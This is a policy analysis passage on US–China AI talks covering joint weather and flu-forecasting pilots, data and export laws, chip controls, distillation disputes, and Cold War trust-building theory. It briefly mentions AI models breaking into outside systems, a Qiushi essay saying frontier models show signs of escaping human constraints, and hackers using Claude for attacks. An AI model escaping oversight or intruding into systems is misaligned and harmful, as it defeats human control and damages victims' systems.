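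The two countries could run a trial in Vietnam over two typhoon seasons. Before each storm, the Chinese and US weather agencies (CMA and NOAA) would send rainfall forecasts from their AI models to the Vietnamese weather service, which would check them against its own rain gauges. The trial would succeed if the combined forecast gave, say, six more hours of warning than the service's existing forecast without more false alarms. The agencies would have to set that target in advance, because otherwise they could claim success by choosing any measure that had improved.

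Vietnam would also benefit from not having to choose between rival suppliers. According to East View Press' *AI for Good*, the China Meteorological Administration has already donated, on its own, an AI warning system for several kinds of disaster to Djibouti and Mongolia. A joint offer could also help farmers. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tests the Chinese model FuXi alongside GraphCast and a European model on the Indian monsoon, whose arrival farmers use to decide when to plant.

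A joint weather-forecasting project would need very little computing power. One 16-day forecast from NOAA's AI model, a version of GraphCast, takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the older model, TechSpot reported. That figure excludes training, but training can also take little computing. The smallest model in *Sonny-ENS* (2026) trained for the equivalent of 1.3 days on a single graphics chip and still beat the European centre's physics-based system by about 3%. Google's FGN, a top model, took 490 chip-days and was about 6% better than the larger version of Sonny-ENS. Even that is far less computing than a frontier language model needs, so American limits on chip sales would hardly affect the project.

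Most of the money would pay for staff. Ten specialists at $200,000 a year each would cost $4 million over two years, and gauges and travel might add another $1–2 million.

### How software warns of an outbreak

The simplest warning system compares the number of sick people with the number expected. If a city normally has about 100 cases of severe pneumonia in a January week, give or take 15, the software might raise an alarm when the count passes 130. More advanced systems combine several kinds of data.

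| Data | What they can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from clinics and hospitals | A rise in an illness | Arrive late, and doctors may not test for a new disease |
| Virus genomes | A new virus or variant | Few patients' samples reach a sequencing laboratory |
| Sewage samples | Infection among people who never see a doctor | Need a test for a known virus |
| News and social media | Rumours of an outbreak within hours | False alarms and censorship |
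| Flight data | Where travellers may carry the disease | Say nothing about who is ill |

The output may be an alert, an estimate of current cases, a forecast for the next few weeks or a list of cities at risk. People still have to check whether an alert is real, usually by calling a hospital and testing patients.

Reporting delays can make even a good model's estimates wrong. Suppose that by Thursday, hospitals have reported 40 people who fell ill on Monday. Normally half of all cases reach the database within three days, so the model estimates that the true number is 80. But if a public holiday has slowed reporting and only a quarter have arrived, the true number is 160. The model can correct for this only if it has records of how quickly earlier reports arrived, and published weekly totals don't normally include them.

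More data do not always help. Google tried to estimate influenza levels from people's searches, but in the 2012–13 season its estimate of doctor visits for flu was about double the official figure.

Missing data are a worse problem, because no algorithm can find cases that nobody has recorded. After SARS, China built a national system through which hospitals could report unusual diseases directly. In December 2019 hospitals in Wuhan did not enter the first Covid-19 cases promptly, because local officials wanted to control what went in. At least two automated services, HealthMap and BlueDot, detected the outbreak at the end of that month, but only after reports had appeared online.

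Sometimes the data exist but nobody acts on them. On December 28, 2019, a scientist in Beijing submitted an almost complete genome of the new coronavirus to a database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The submission lacked some technical details, the scientist did not answer a request for them, and the NIH never published it. Another Chinese laboratory released the genome two weeks later. Software that screened incoming genomes for unknown relatives of dangerous viruses might have flagged the first submission, but only a person assigned to follow up with Beijing could have acted on the warning.

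### What a joint outbreak project would add

Both countries already publish weekly influenza reports, so a joint project would have to add to them. Each country's disease agency could share counts by region and age group, keep every earlier version, and publish virus genomes within a fixed number of days. Teams from both countries would then use the same data to forecast the next four weeks.

Two influenza seasons would be enough to measure how many reports arrived on time, how long genomes took to appear, and whether the forecasts beat a simple guess that next week will look like this week. The first two measures matter more than the third because prompt reporting shows that officials did what they promised, while a good forecast could result from a mild season.

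The cost would probably be similar to the weather trial's, since both countries already have the laboratories. Seasonal influenza is a sensible choice because reporting it embarrasses nobody. For the same reason, two good seasons wouldn't prove that either government would report a new disease as quickly.

### What the law allows

The main legal basis for joint government research is the US–China Science and Technology Agreement, which the two governments renewed in December 2024. The renewal runs for five years from August 27, 2024 and covers climate research and the collection of influenza and air-quality data (Lan, 2024, *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*). It excludes work on critical and emerging technologies, and the State Department counts AI among these (Associated Press, *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*). Officials could therefore use the agreement to exchange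 data for climate and health projects, but not to develop the AI.

It is less clear how strictly the exclusion applies. Using a published model to study typhoons seems to be weather research, while training a new one together seems to be AI development. American officials would probably have to settle this in advance, because the renewed agreement narrows cooperation to avoid sensitive technologies and requires prior clearance within the US government, according to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025). The agreement also covers only work between governments, which is a serious gap because Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Huawei built many of the leading models in this field.

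American caution reflects past experience. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) reports that in 2017 US patent officials identified over 400 Chinese patents that were tied to projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. A project that published all its software and results would largely avoid that problem.

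Personal data fall under separate rules. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give China access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. The threshold is 100 people for human genomes and 10,000 for health records, even if names are removed or the files are encrypted. The rule is aimed mainly at commercial deals and exempts official US government business, so the two countries' disease agencies could probably still exchange data. Universities and companies would have to be more careful. The NIH has also barred Chinese institutions from its restricted databases of patient data and, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, has stopped researchers from passing its grants on to foreign partners.

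China's limits are at least as strict. Under its 2021 Data Security Law and later rules, anyone exporting "important data" needs a government security assessment. So does an organisation that sends sensitive personal information on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year. Foreign organisations may not collect Chinese people's genetic material themselves, and joint research using it generally needs approval. A virus genome isn't human genetic material, but biosafety rules require permission to send the virus itself abroad. Weather data can be sensitive too. In 2023 China's Ministry of State Security said it had found hundreds of illegal weather stations, some of them sending data abroad in real time.

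The renewed science agreement has an annex on sharing government data, which CSIS considers a step towards solving this problem, but the agencies must choose to use it. The simplest way round most of these rules is for each country to keep its own records, run the same published software on them, and exchange only totals and forecast scores. The partners would have to trust each other's totals, so this works better for weather, which satellites can check, than for disease.

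### Are these projects the right place to start?

The case for starting with climate and health is that the risks are low and the benefits are easy to see. A weather model can't write a computer virus or escape from a test. The agencies involved have also worked alongside each other for years in the WMO's trials. Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, told a conference in Shanghai in October 2026 that governments should define the limits of national security more clearly and that most green technologies should fall outside them (Peng and Zhang, 2026, *Beyond political cycles*).

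Climate cooperation, however, is politically riskier than it looks. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on governing AI intensified under the second Trump administration, while climate channels did not survive the political freeze. Trump has withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization, so an American official might find it easier to defend a project on AI safety than one with "climate" in its name. A climate project would be easier to defend if it were called "disaster warning".

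The stronger objection is that better typhoon warnings would do nothing about the dangers that led the governments to discuss AI. Officials would not learn from either project how to respond when a model breaks into a foreign computer system, or whether the next frontier model could help a terrorist. At the same Shanghai conference, Yang Bin, a dean at Tsinghua University, urged governments to deal with AI's risks before a major accident forces them to.

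Climate and health projects need not compete with AI safety work, because meteorologists and epidemiologists would run them while Bessent's team and its Chinese counterparts dealt with incidents and testing. But the presidents could announce a weather project as their main result on AI and then feel less pressure to finish the incident channel. The typhoon trial is worth doing for the people in the storm's path, but it should not count as progress on AI safety.

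## Which disputes limit what can be agreed?

The United States and China disagree over chips, copied models, hacking and who should make the rules for AI, even as their officials discuss AI safety. Chips are the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen. Stanciuc reported that after the September 2026 session in New York, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Two months later, the United States tightened those controls.

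### Chips

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to build frontier models. But the companies could still rent access to the chips from data centres abroad. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could legally import Nvidia chips and sell a Chinese company time on them over the internet.

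The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in November 2026 to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That many chips are enough for many ordinary business uses but far too few to train a frontier model. Networked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work among several buildings.

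Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to chips in overseas data centres (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

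China went ahead with the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the US rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors took effect. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

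American policy on direct sales has been less strict. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the two chipmakers had asked to sell. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that a House committee published these figures in November. Approval did not always lead to a sale, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Bessent said after Shenzhen that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", which offered China no relief but suggested that he did not plan to add more.

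Bessent's role makes it harder to keep chips out of the AI talks. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November chip rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Bessent leads both the Treasury and the AI dialogue, so Chinese negotiators have good reason to raise chips with him even if they are not on the agenda.

The dispute has little effect on the incident channel, which needs no advanced chips. It is a much bigger obstacle to verification, because Chinese officials would reasonably worry that the US government would use any inspection of their data centres to look for smuggled chips.

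### Copying through distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say that the Chinese government probably knew.

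The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to how the companies got access and how much they took. They say the companies broke the American developers' terms of use by sending requests through intermediaries that hid their origin, and by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of engineers. Moonshot allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

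China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also said that China remained willing to hold the AI dialogue. The comparison with American companies is only partly convincing, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to use, whereas the American complaint is about closed models and disguised customers.

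Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers have gained by copying American models through distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. These are good evidence that distillation is common, but they can't show how far behind the companies would be without it. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that an earlier Reuters review found Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This military use makes it harder for American officials to treat distillation as a purely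 commercial matter.

The dispute directly obstructs joint testing of closed models. A Chinese researcher who sends an American model thousands of test questions looks much like an engineer copying it. The three agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying, so an honest tester could receive deliberately worse answers and draw the wrong conclusions about the model. Companies will also be reluctant to share full records of a model's reasoning, which are among the most useful material for distillation.

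Agreed test accounts might help. Each government could register a few laboratories, and companies could limit how many questions those laboratories asked. But a company would still have to trust that nobody passed the answers to its competitors.

### Hacking

According to *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026), the American side reportedly planned to bring up AI-directed cyberattacks in September. The AI items that the two governments published after the summit do not mention these attacks.

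American officials worry about attacks by the Chinese state and about attacks by anyone who downloads a powerful Chinese model. The best-known public case of AI-directed hacking by a state, however, involved an American model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic could detect the hackers and close their accounts, which it could not have done if they had used a downloaded model. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, so American officials have reason to worry about them even when the Chinese government is not involved in an attack.

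The United States has also restricted Chinese AI to protect its own data. On October 19, 2026, it ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had, because the software might send sensitive information to China. According to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026), there was no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek in its working systems. The order therefore probably mattered more as a signal than as a practical measure.

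China also accuses the United States of hacking. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking into the centre that keeps the country's official time. The Chinese government routinely denies American charges of hacking and usually replies that the United States is the worst offender.

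In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its own companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, though the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, which neither government wanted to give up. For the same reason, the AI dialogue is unlikely to produce a useful exchange of information about unpatched software flaws.

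### China's draft export controls

China is also preparing to restrict exports of its own AI technology. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not the use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

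ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) explains that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This could delay some joint work. For example, the Chinese weather agency might need to register or get a licence before installing an unpublished AI model in Vietnam. A joint test of a model that anyone can download should be unaffected.

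A month after China proposed its controls, the United States formally removed a control of its own on model weights, part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had never enforced. American policy now concentrates on the chips needed to build models, where the United States has the advantage, while China is giving itself the power to withhold models and know-how. China could use that power to prevent misuse, as the ministry says, or to bargain for chips.

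None of these measures has stopped the AI talks.

| Date (2026) | Measure | What followed in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation | First session of the dialogue, September 20 |
| October 16 | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | No announced session that month |
| October 19 | US orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek | China asks the US to make good use of the dialogue, October 20 |
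| November 16 | US publishes the rule on remote access to chips | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen, November 19 |

China made its October 20 request in the same statement that condemned the DeepSeek order, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China evidently sees the dialogue as a place to complain about American restrictions, which gives it a reason to keep attending when relations get worse. But complaints could take up the time meant for discussing safety, as they did in Geneva.

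### Who should make the rules?

Trump opposes global regulation of AI and has shown little interest in regulating it at home. Before he met Xi in September, he wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he spoke of joint guardrails but also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

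China wants the United Nations to take the lead and has also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered to host the organization's headquarters there. Xi promoted it at the APEC summit that autumn. A year after Li's announcement, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times.

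These two proposals would give China different kinds of influence. At the United Nations, China and the United States are two of the five countries with a Security Council veto. China would have much more control over the agenda of an organisation that it founded and hosted, and American officials would probably see any rules made there as Chinese rules. Developing countries may still find the organisation attractive if it offers them training, computing power or cheap models.

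The disagreement matters little for the incident channel, but it would become an obstacle if the two governments wrote a common standard for testing models. They could agree in advance to apply the standard only to themselves, but that would leave out every other country that develops or uses the same models.

### Pressure at home

Many members of Congress want tighter controls on chips than Trump does. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and require the Commerce Department to track chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's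 Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

If Congress put the export controls into law, Trump would find it harder to relax them in a deal with Xi. That might help the AI talks by removing a tempting trade, but it would also give China one less reason to attend.

The administration is divided over the enforcement of export controls. Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it". If Trump is right, concern for the relationship has already weakened enforcement, which opponents of closer ties fear.

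American companies also disagree with one another. Nvidia has sought to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of copying their models. Other American companies use Chinese models because the models are cheap and easy to adapt. The Republican chairs of two House committees criticised this use in a November report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

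Some influential people in China worry about AI itself. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, as quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

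The essay weakens the old American impression that Chinese officials consider loss of control too abstract to discuss. But it isn't a negotiating position, and the Chinese government also wants companies to use AI as widely as possible. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the country's main priority was to use AI in its economy, particularly in factories, Asia Times reported. An official who took both messages seriously might support an incident channel but resist any rule that slowed adoption.

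### The case against talking

Some American opponents of cooperation fear that it would slow the United States, the leading country in AI. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it, and that the United States should therefore develop it as fast as possible. He was writing about AI policy in general, but his argument extends to talks with China. A shared limit on the most advanced models would affect American companies first, because they are closest to it, and China might not enforce the limit when its own companies reached it.

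Andreessen's argument would be a good one against a treaty that restricted development, but it is weak against what the two governments have discussed so far. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Many American developers already test their models before release, and an incident channel would not delay anything. The argument would be stronger if the two sides agreed on thresholds that could block a release.

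Chen Xia, a columnist in China's Shandong province, makes almost the opposite complaint, arguing that the United States is using the talks to promote rules that serve its own interests and keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage, according to Asia Times. The fear is reasonable for standards that only the richest companies can meet, and Bessent encouraged it by speaking of spreading American practices and values to the world. But China can refuse a rule it dislikes, and it would benefit from prompt warnings because American companies' models have broken into outside systems several times this year.

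Other critics worry about leaks. In the Heritage Foundation's analysis of the Beijing summit, Andrew Harding predicts that China will continue to hack American infrastructure and accuses it of stealing intellectual property. He advises the administration to reject Chinese trade and investment proposals unless they pose no national security risk or one that can be fully controlled. Harding does not discuss the AI dialogue, but his standard would rule out most technical exchanges.

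Harding's standard is sensible for test material and unreleased models, but too strict for definitions or a list of contacts. If the American agencies are right about distillation, Chinese companies have learned far more by using American models than they could from a few meetings on safety, and stopping the talks would not prevent distillation.

The third worry is that China will offer cooperation on AI safety in exchange for chips. Liu warns in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that China could use the new Board of Investment to seek looser restrictions in return for purchases or other concessions. The AI dialogue could serve the same purpose, especially as Bessent handles both subjects. An American president who wanted a success before an election might give up lasting controls for a safety promise that nobody could check.

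Somewhat reassuringly, China took part in both the New York and Shenzhen meetings in 2026, even though the United States kept chip controls out of the New York talks and tightened them just before Shenzhen. But this covers only a few months, and China may be waiting for a better moment to ask for concessions. Chen expects the United States to concede nothing on chips, and therefore predicted that the September talks would produce only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". That prediction looks fairly accurate so far, because the incident channel still has no public rules.

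### Does the American lead make agreement easier?

Bessent told CNBC in May that the United States and China could hold the talks because "we are in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). The Daily Signal reported that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead (*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He didn't explain this in detail, but he probably meant that a country that is ahead can talk about risk without fearing that it will fall behind, and can expect its own methods to become the standard.

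Chinese state media and commentators, by contrast, say the Trump administration asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. A more general argument is that rivals have more reason to agree when they are nearly equal, because neither can expect to win easily, an accident by either can harm the other, and a common rule restricts both about equally.

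Bessent's explanation, the American lead in AI, does not fit the timing well. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks failed, and in 2025, when the Trump administration held no official talks on AI. A lead may make an American president more comfortable with talking, but it isn't enough. In the same May interview, Bessent described the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model, which had given both governments a new reason to worry about who might use such systems. That worry probably explains the change better than the lead does.

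The history of nuclear weapons suggests that whether one side's lead prevents agreement depends on the kind of agreement. In 1946 the United States, which then had the only atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were in place. In 1963 the two countries set up the hotline and, with Britain, banned most nuclear tests, although the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

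By that precedent, the United States and China can set up an incident channel regardless of who is ahead, but limits on the models themselves may have to wait until both governments accept that neither will win. Trump does not seem to accept that yet. In July he said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". Chinese models are only months behind, so Xi has little reason to give up hope of winning either.

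## Would tangible results build trust?

Neither government seems ready to limit its own frontier models, but experts in both countries argue that smaller agreements could make larger ones possible. In their view, an AI accident, or a terrorist with a powerful model, could hurt either country, so each has a reason to act even while it distrusts the other. If the two governments then achieve something small and visible together, each learns that the other keeps its promises, and both can risk a larger step.

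Xiao Qian of Tsinghua gives the fullest Chinese version of this argument in *Beyond the AI Race*. She considers sweeping agreements unrealistic and calls for "incremental trust-building through practical cooperation". She wants exchanges on how to evaluate models, exercises in which officials respond to a system failure that looks like an attack, agreed terms, and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear. She expects these to restore only "a minimal level of trust", enough to manage the risks. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she adds that AI safety may become one of the most important tests of whether the two countries can still cooperate.

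Sun thinks that early steps would have "demonstrative value" for other countries and that a focus on risk could turn the two rivals into "co-risk bearers". A commentary in China-US Focus calls for "visible, tangible and sustainable outcomes", but its examples are trade, counternarcotics and contacts between ordinary people.

On the American side, The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) proposes starting with models whose weights anyone can download, because both sides can check them and have an interest in their safety. A technical working group would share concerns and best practices, then perhaps write common standards for the riskiest of these models. Philip Reiner told the World Economic Forum that work on incident reports, safety benchmarks and fixes for open-source safety tools could create "renewed trust". Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with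 "selective sharing", such as using public information to discuss worrying incidents, and "build this as we go along", according to China Daily. He and Matt Sheehan would count regular talks and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents as results.

Chan and Xiao recommend similar first steps for different reasons. Xiao hopes these steps will produce some trust, while Chan says in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* that reducing shared risks "does not require broad trust".

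The last part of the argument, that small successes lead to larger ones, is the most doubtful. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which she said makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

### How rivals misread each other

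The theory behind small steps comes largely from the Cold War. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how two countries that both want peace can still frighten each other. What one country does to feel safe often makes another feel less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts.

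The dilemma gets worse when leaders assume everyone can see their good intentions. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the new NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors. He said any nation that felt threatened should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them, which implied that a Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet guilt.

American officials could make the same mistake about chips. They regard export controls as defensive, while Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor quoted by East View Press, says that the abuse of security arguments has severely damaged trust in technology cooperation. Zhang's complaint doesn't show whether China wants the chips for aggression, and Jervis also describes the danger of judging an adversary too generously. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, which helped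 lead to a war that devastated Europe.

Jervis suggests dividing one large transaction into several small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has cooperated, loses little if the other cheats, and gains less from cheating once than from continuing to cooperate. But this works only if each side would rather cooperate than exploit the other. If either government cares more about winning the AI race than about avoiding an accident, it could cooperate in the small transactions and cheat in a large one.

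### Osgood's plan and the test ban of 1963

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start reducing tension when neither side trusts the other enough to negotiate. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One country announces a conciliatory step and takes it without waiting for a deal. The step must be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the first country takes a bigger one. If the rival doesn't, the first country can reverse its step.

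President John F. Kennedy tried something very similar. On June 10, 1963, he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union responded in kind, and within two months the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, Matthew Bunn of Harvard also credits the approach with reciprocal cuts in military budgets, production of nuclear material for weapons, and troops at the front in Central Europe.

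Kennedy's success had other causes too. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and they had been discussing a test ban since 1958. A ban on atmospheric tests was also unusually easy to check, because the explosions leave radioactive debris that other countries can detect. Kennedy's step helped to produce a lasting agreement, but it did not end the arms race. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and each country went on to conduct hundreds of them.

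According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, an early discussion of the strategy, supporters of the approach tended to assume that fear and antagonism made negotiated disarmament impossible. The US and Chinese governments are already talking about AI, so there is less need for either to act alone. The closest thing to a unilateral step so far came from American companies. ABC News reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed their AI development in September 2026. But they did so because of safety concerns, not to reassure China, and a company cannot make promises for its government.

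### Why a costly act says more than a statement

A government that plans to cheat can make friendly statements too, so its rival has to look for acts that a cheat would avoid. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows mathematically that such "costly signals" can work only if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. He applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose most famous signal was his December 1988 announcement that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return.

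Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief after new evidence, shows how much the cost matters. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that the Chinese government is cooperative, meaning that it will keep an agreement as long as the United States does. The numbers here are invented.

| Act | Cooperative governments that would do it | Uncooperative governments that would do it | Official's belief if China does it | Official's belief if China does not |
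|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, such as a joint statement | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Costly, such as promptly admitting an embarrassing accident | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |

The results follow from counting 1,000 hypothetical governments, of which 300 are cooperative and 700 are not. The easy act is one that 270 of the cooperative governments and 420 of the others perform, so 270 of the 690 that perform it, or 39%, are cooperative. For the hard act, the numbers are 270 and 140, so 270 of 410, or 66%, are cooperative. Of the 590 governments that do not perform the hard act, only 30, or about 5%, are cooperative.

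The official therefore learns very little from a declaration, and hardly more from a repeated one, because a government that would sign one insincere statement would probably sign another. Chinese officials have the same difficulty with American statements. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* contrasts Trump's conciliatory remarks with new restrictions on Chinese drones and robots and with pressure on other countries over Chinese goods.

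A failed promise lowers trust more than a declaration raises it, and the damage depends partly on why the promise failed. If staff shortages or a change of president meant that only 60% of cooperative governments could perform the costly act, failure would lower the official's belief that the other government is cooperative to 18% instead of 5%. But success would raise it only to 56%. Governments should therefore choose promises that they can keep despite such disruptions.

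The example also shows that seeking tangible results can lower trust as well as raise it. Only 410 of the 1,000 governments would perform the costly act, so the official should expect to be disappointed 59% of the time. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the official's average belief afterwards is still 30%. Anyone who confidently expects joint projects to raise trust is assuming that the other side is more cooperative than the official believes.

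### What happened when people played the game

In later work, Kydd argued that two cooperative states can always find a first step that will reassure them, however little they trust each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. The software made each player either cooperative or hostile, and told players only the chance that their partner was cooperative.

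In the second round, a cooperative player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperated, 33 cents if neither cooperated, and nothing if the partner exploited them. For a hostile player the first two amounts were reversed, so exploitation paid best. A cooperative player therefore gains by cooperating only if the partner is more than 50% likely to do the same, so the costly act in the earlier example would justify cooperation but the cheap one would not.

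The researchers varied the stakes of the first round from one-fifth to twice those of the second. Cooperative players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated when the stakes were lowest, because hostile players lost little by pretending. That share rose to nearly 85% at the highest stakes, but many other cooperative players were afraid to take the risk. Pairs of cooperative players did best in the second round when the first round's stakes were moderate, as Kydd predicted.

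Even then, both players cooperated only slightly more than 40% of the time. Players who started with a one-in-three chance of a cooperative partner did much worse. Even at moderate stakes, 60–80% of cooperative pairs failed to cooperate. Students playing with strangers for small sums are a poor substitute for governments, which have advisers and more than two chances. But the experiment gives good reason to doubt that small steps will work easily when trust is as low as it is between the United States and China.

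### The record of confidence-building measures

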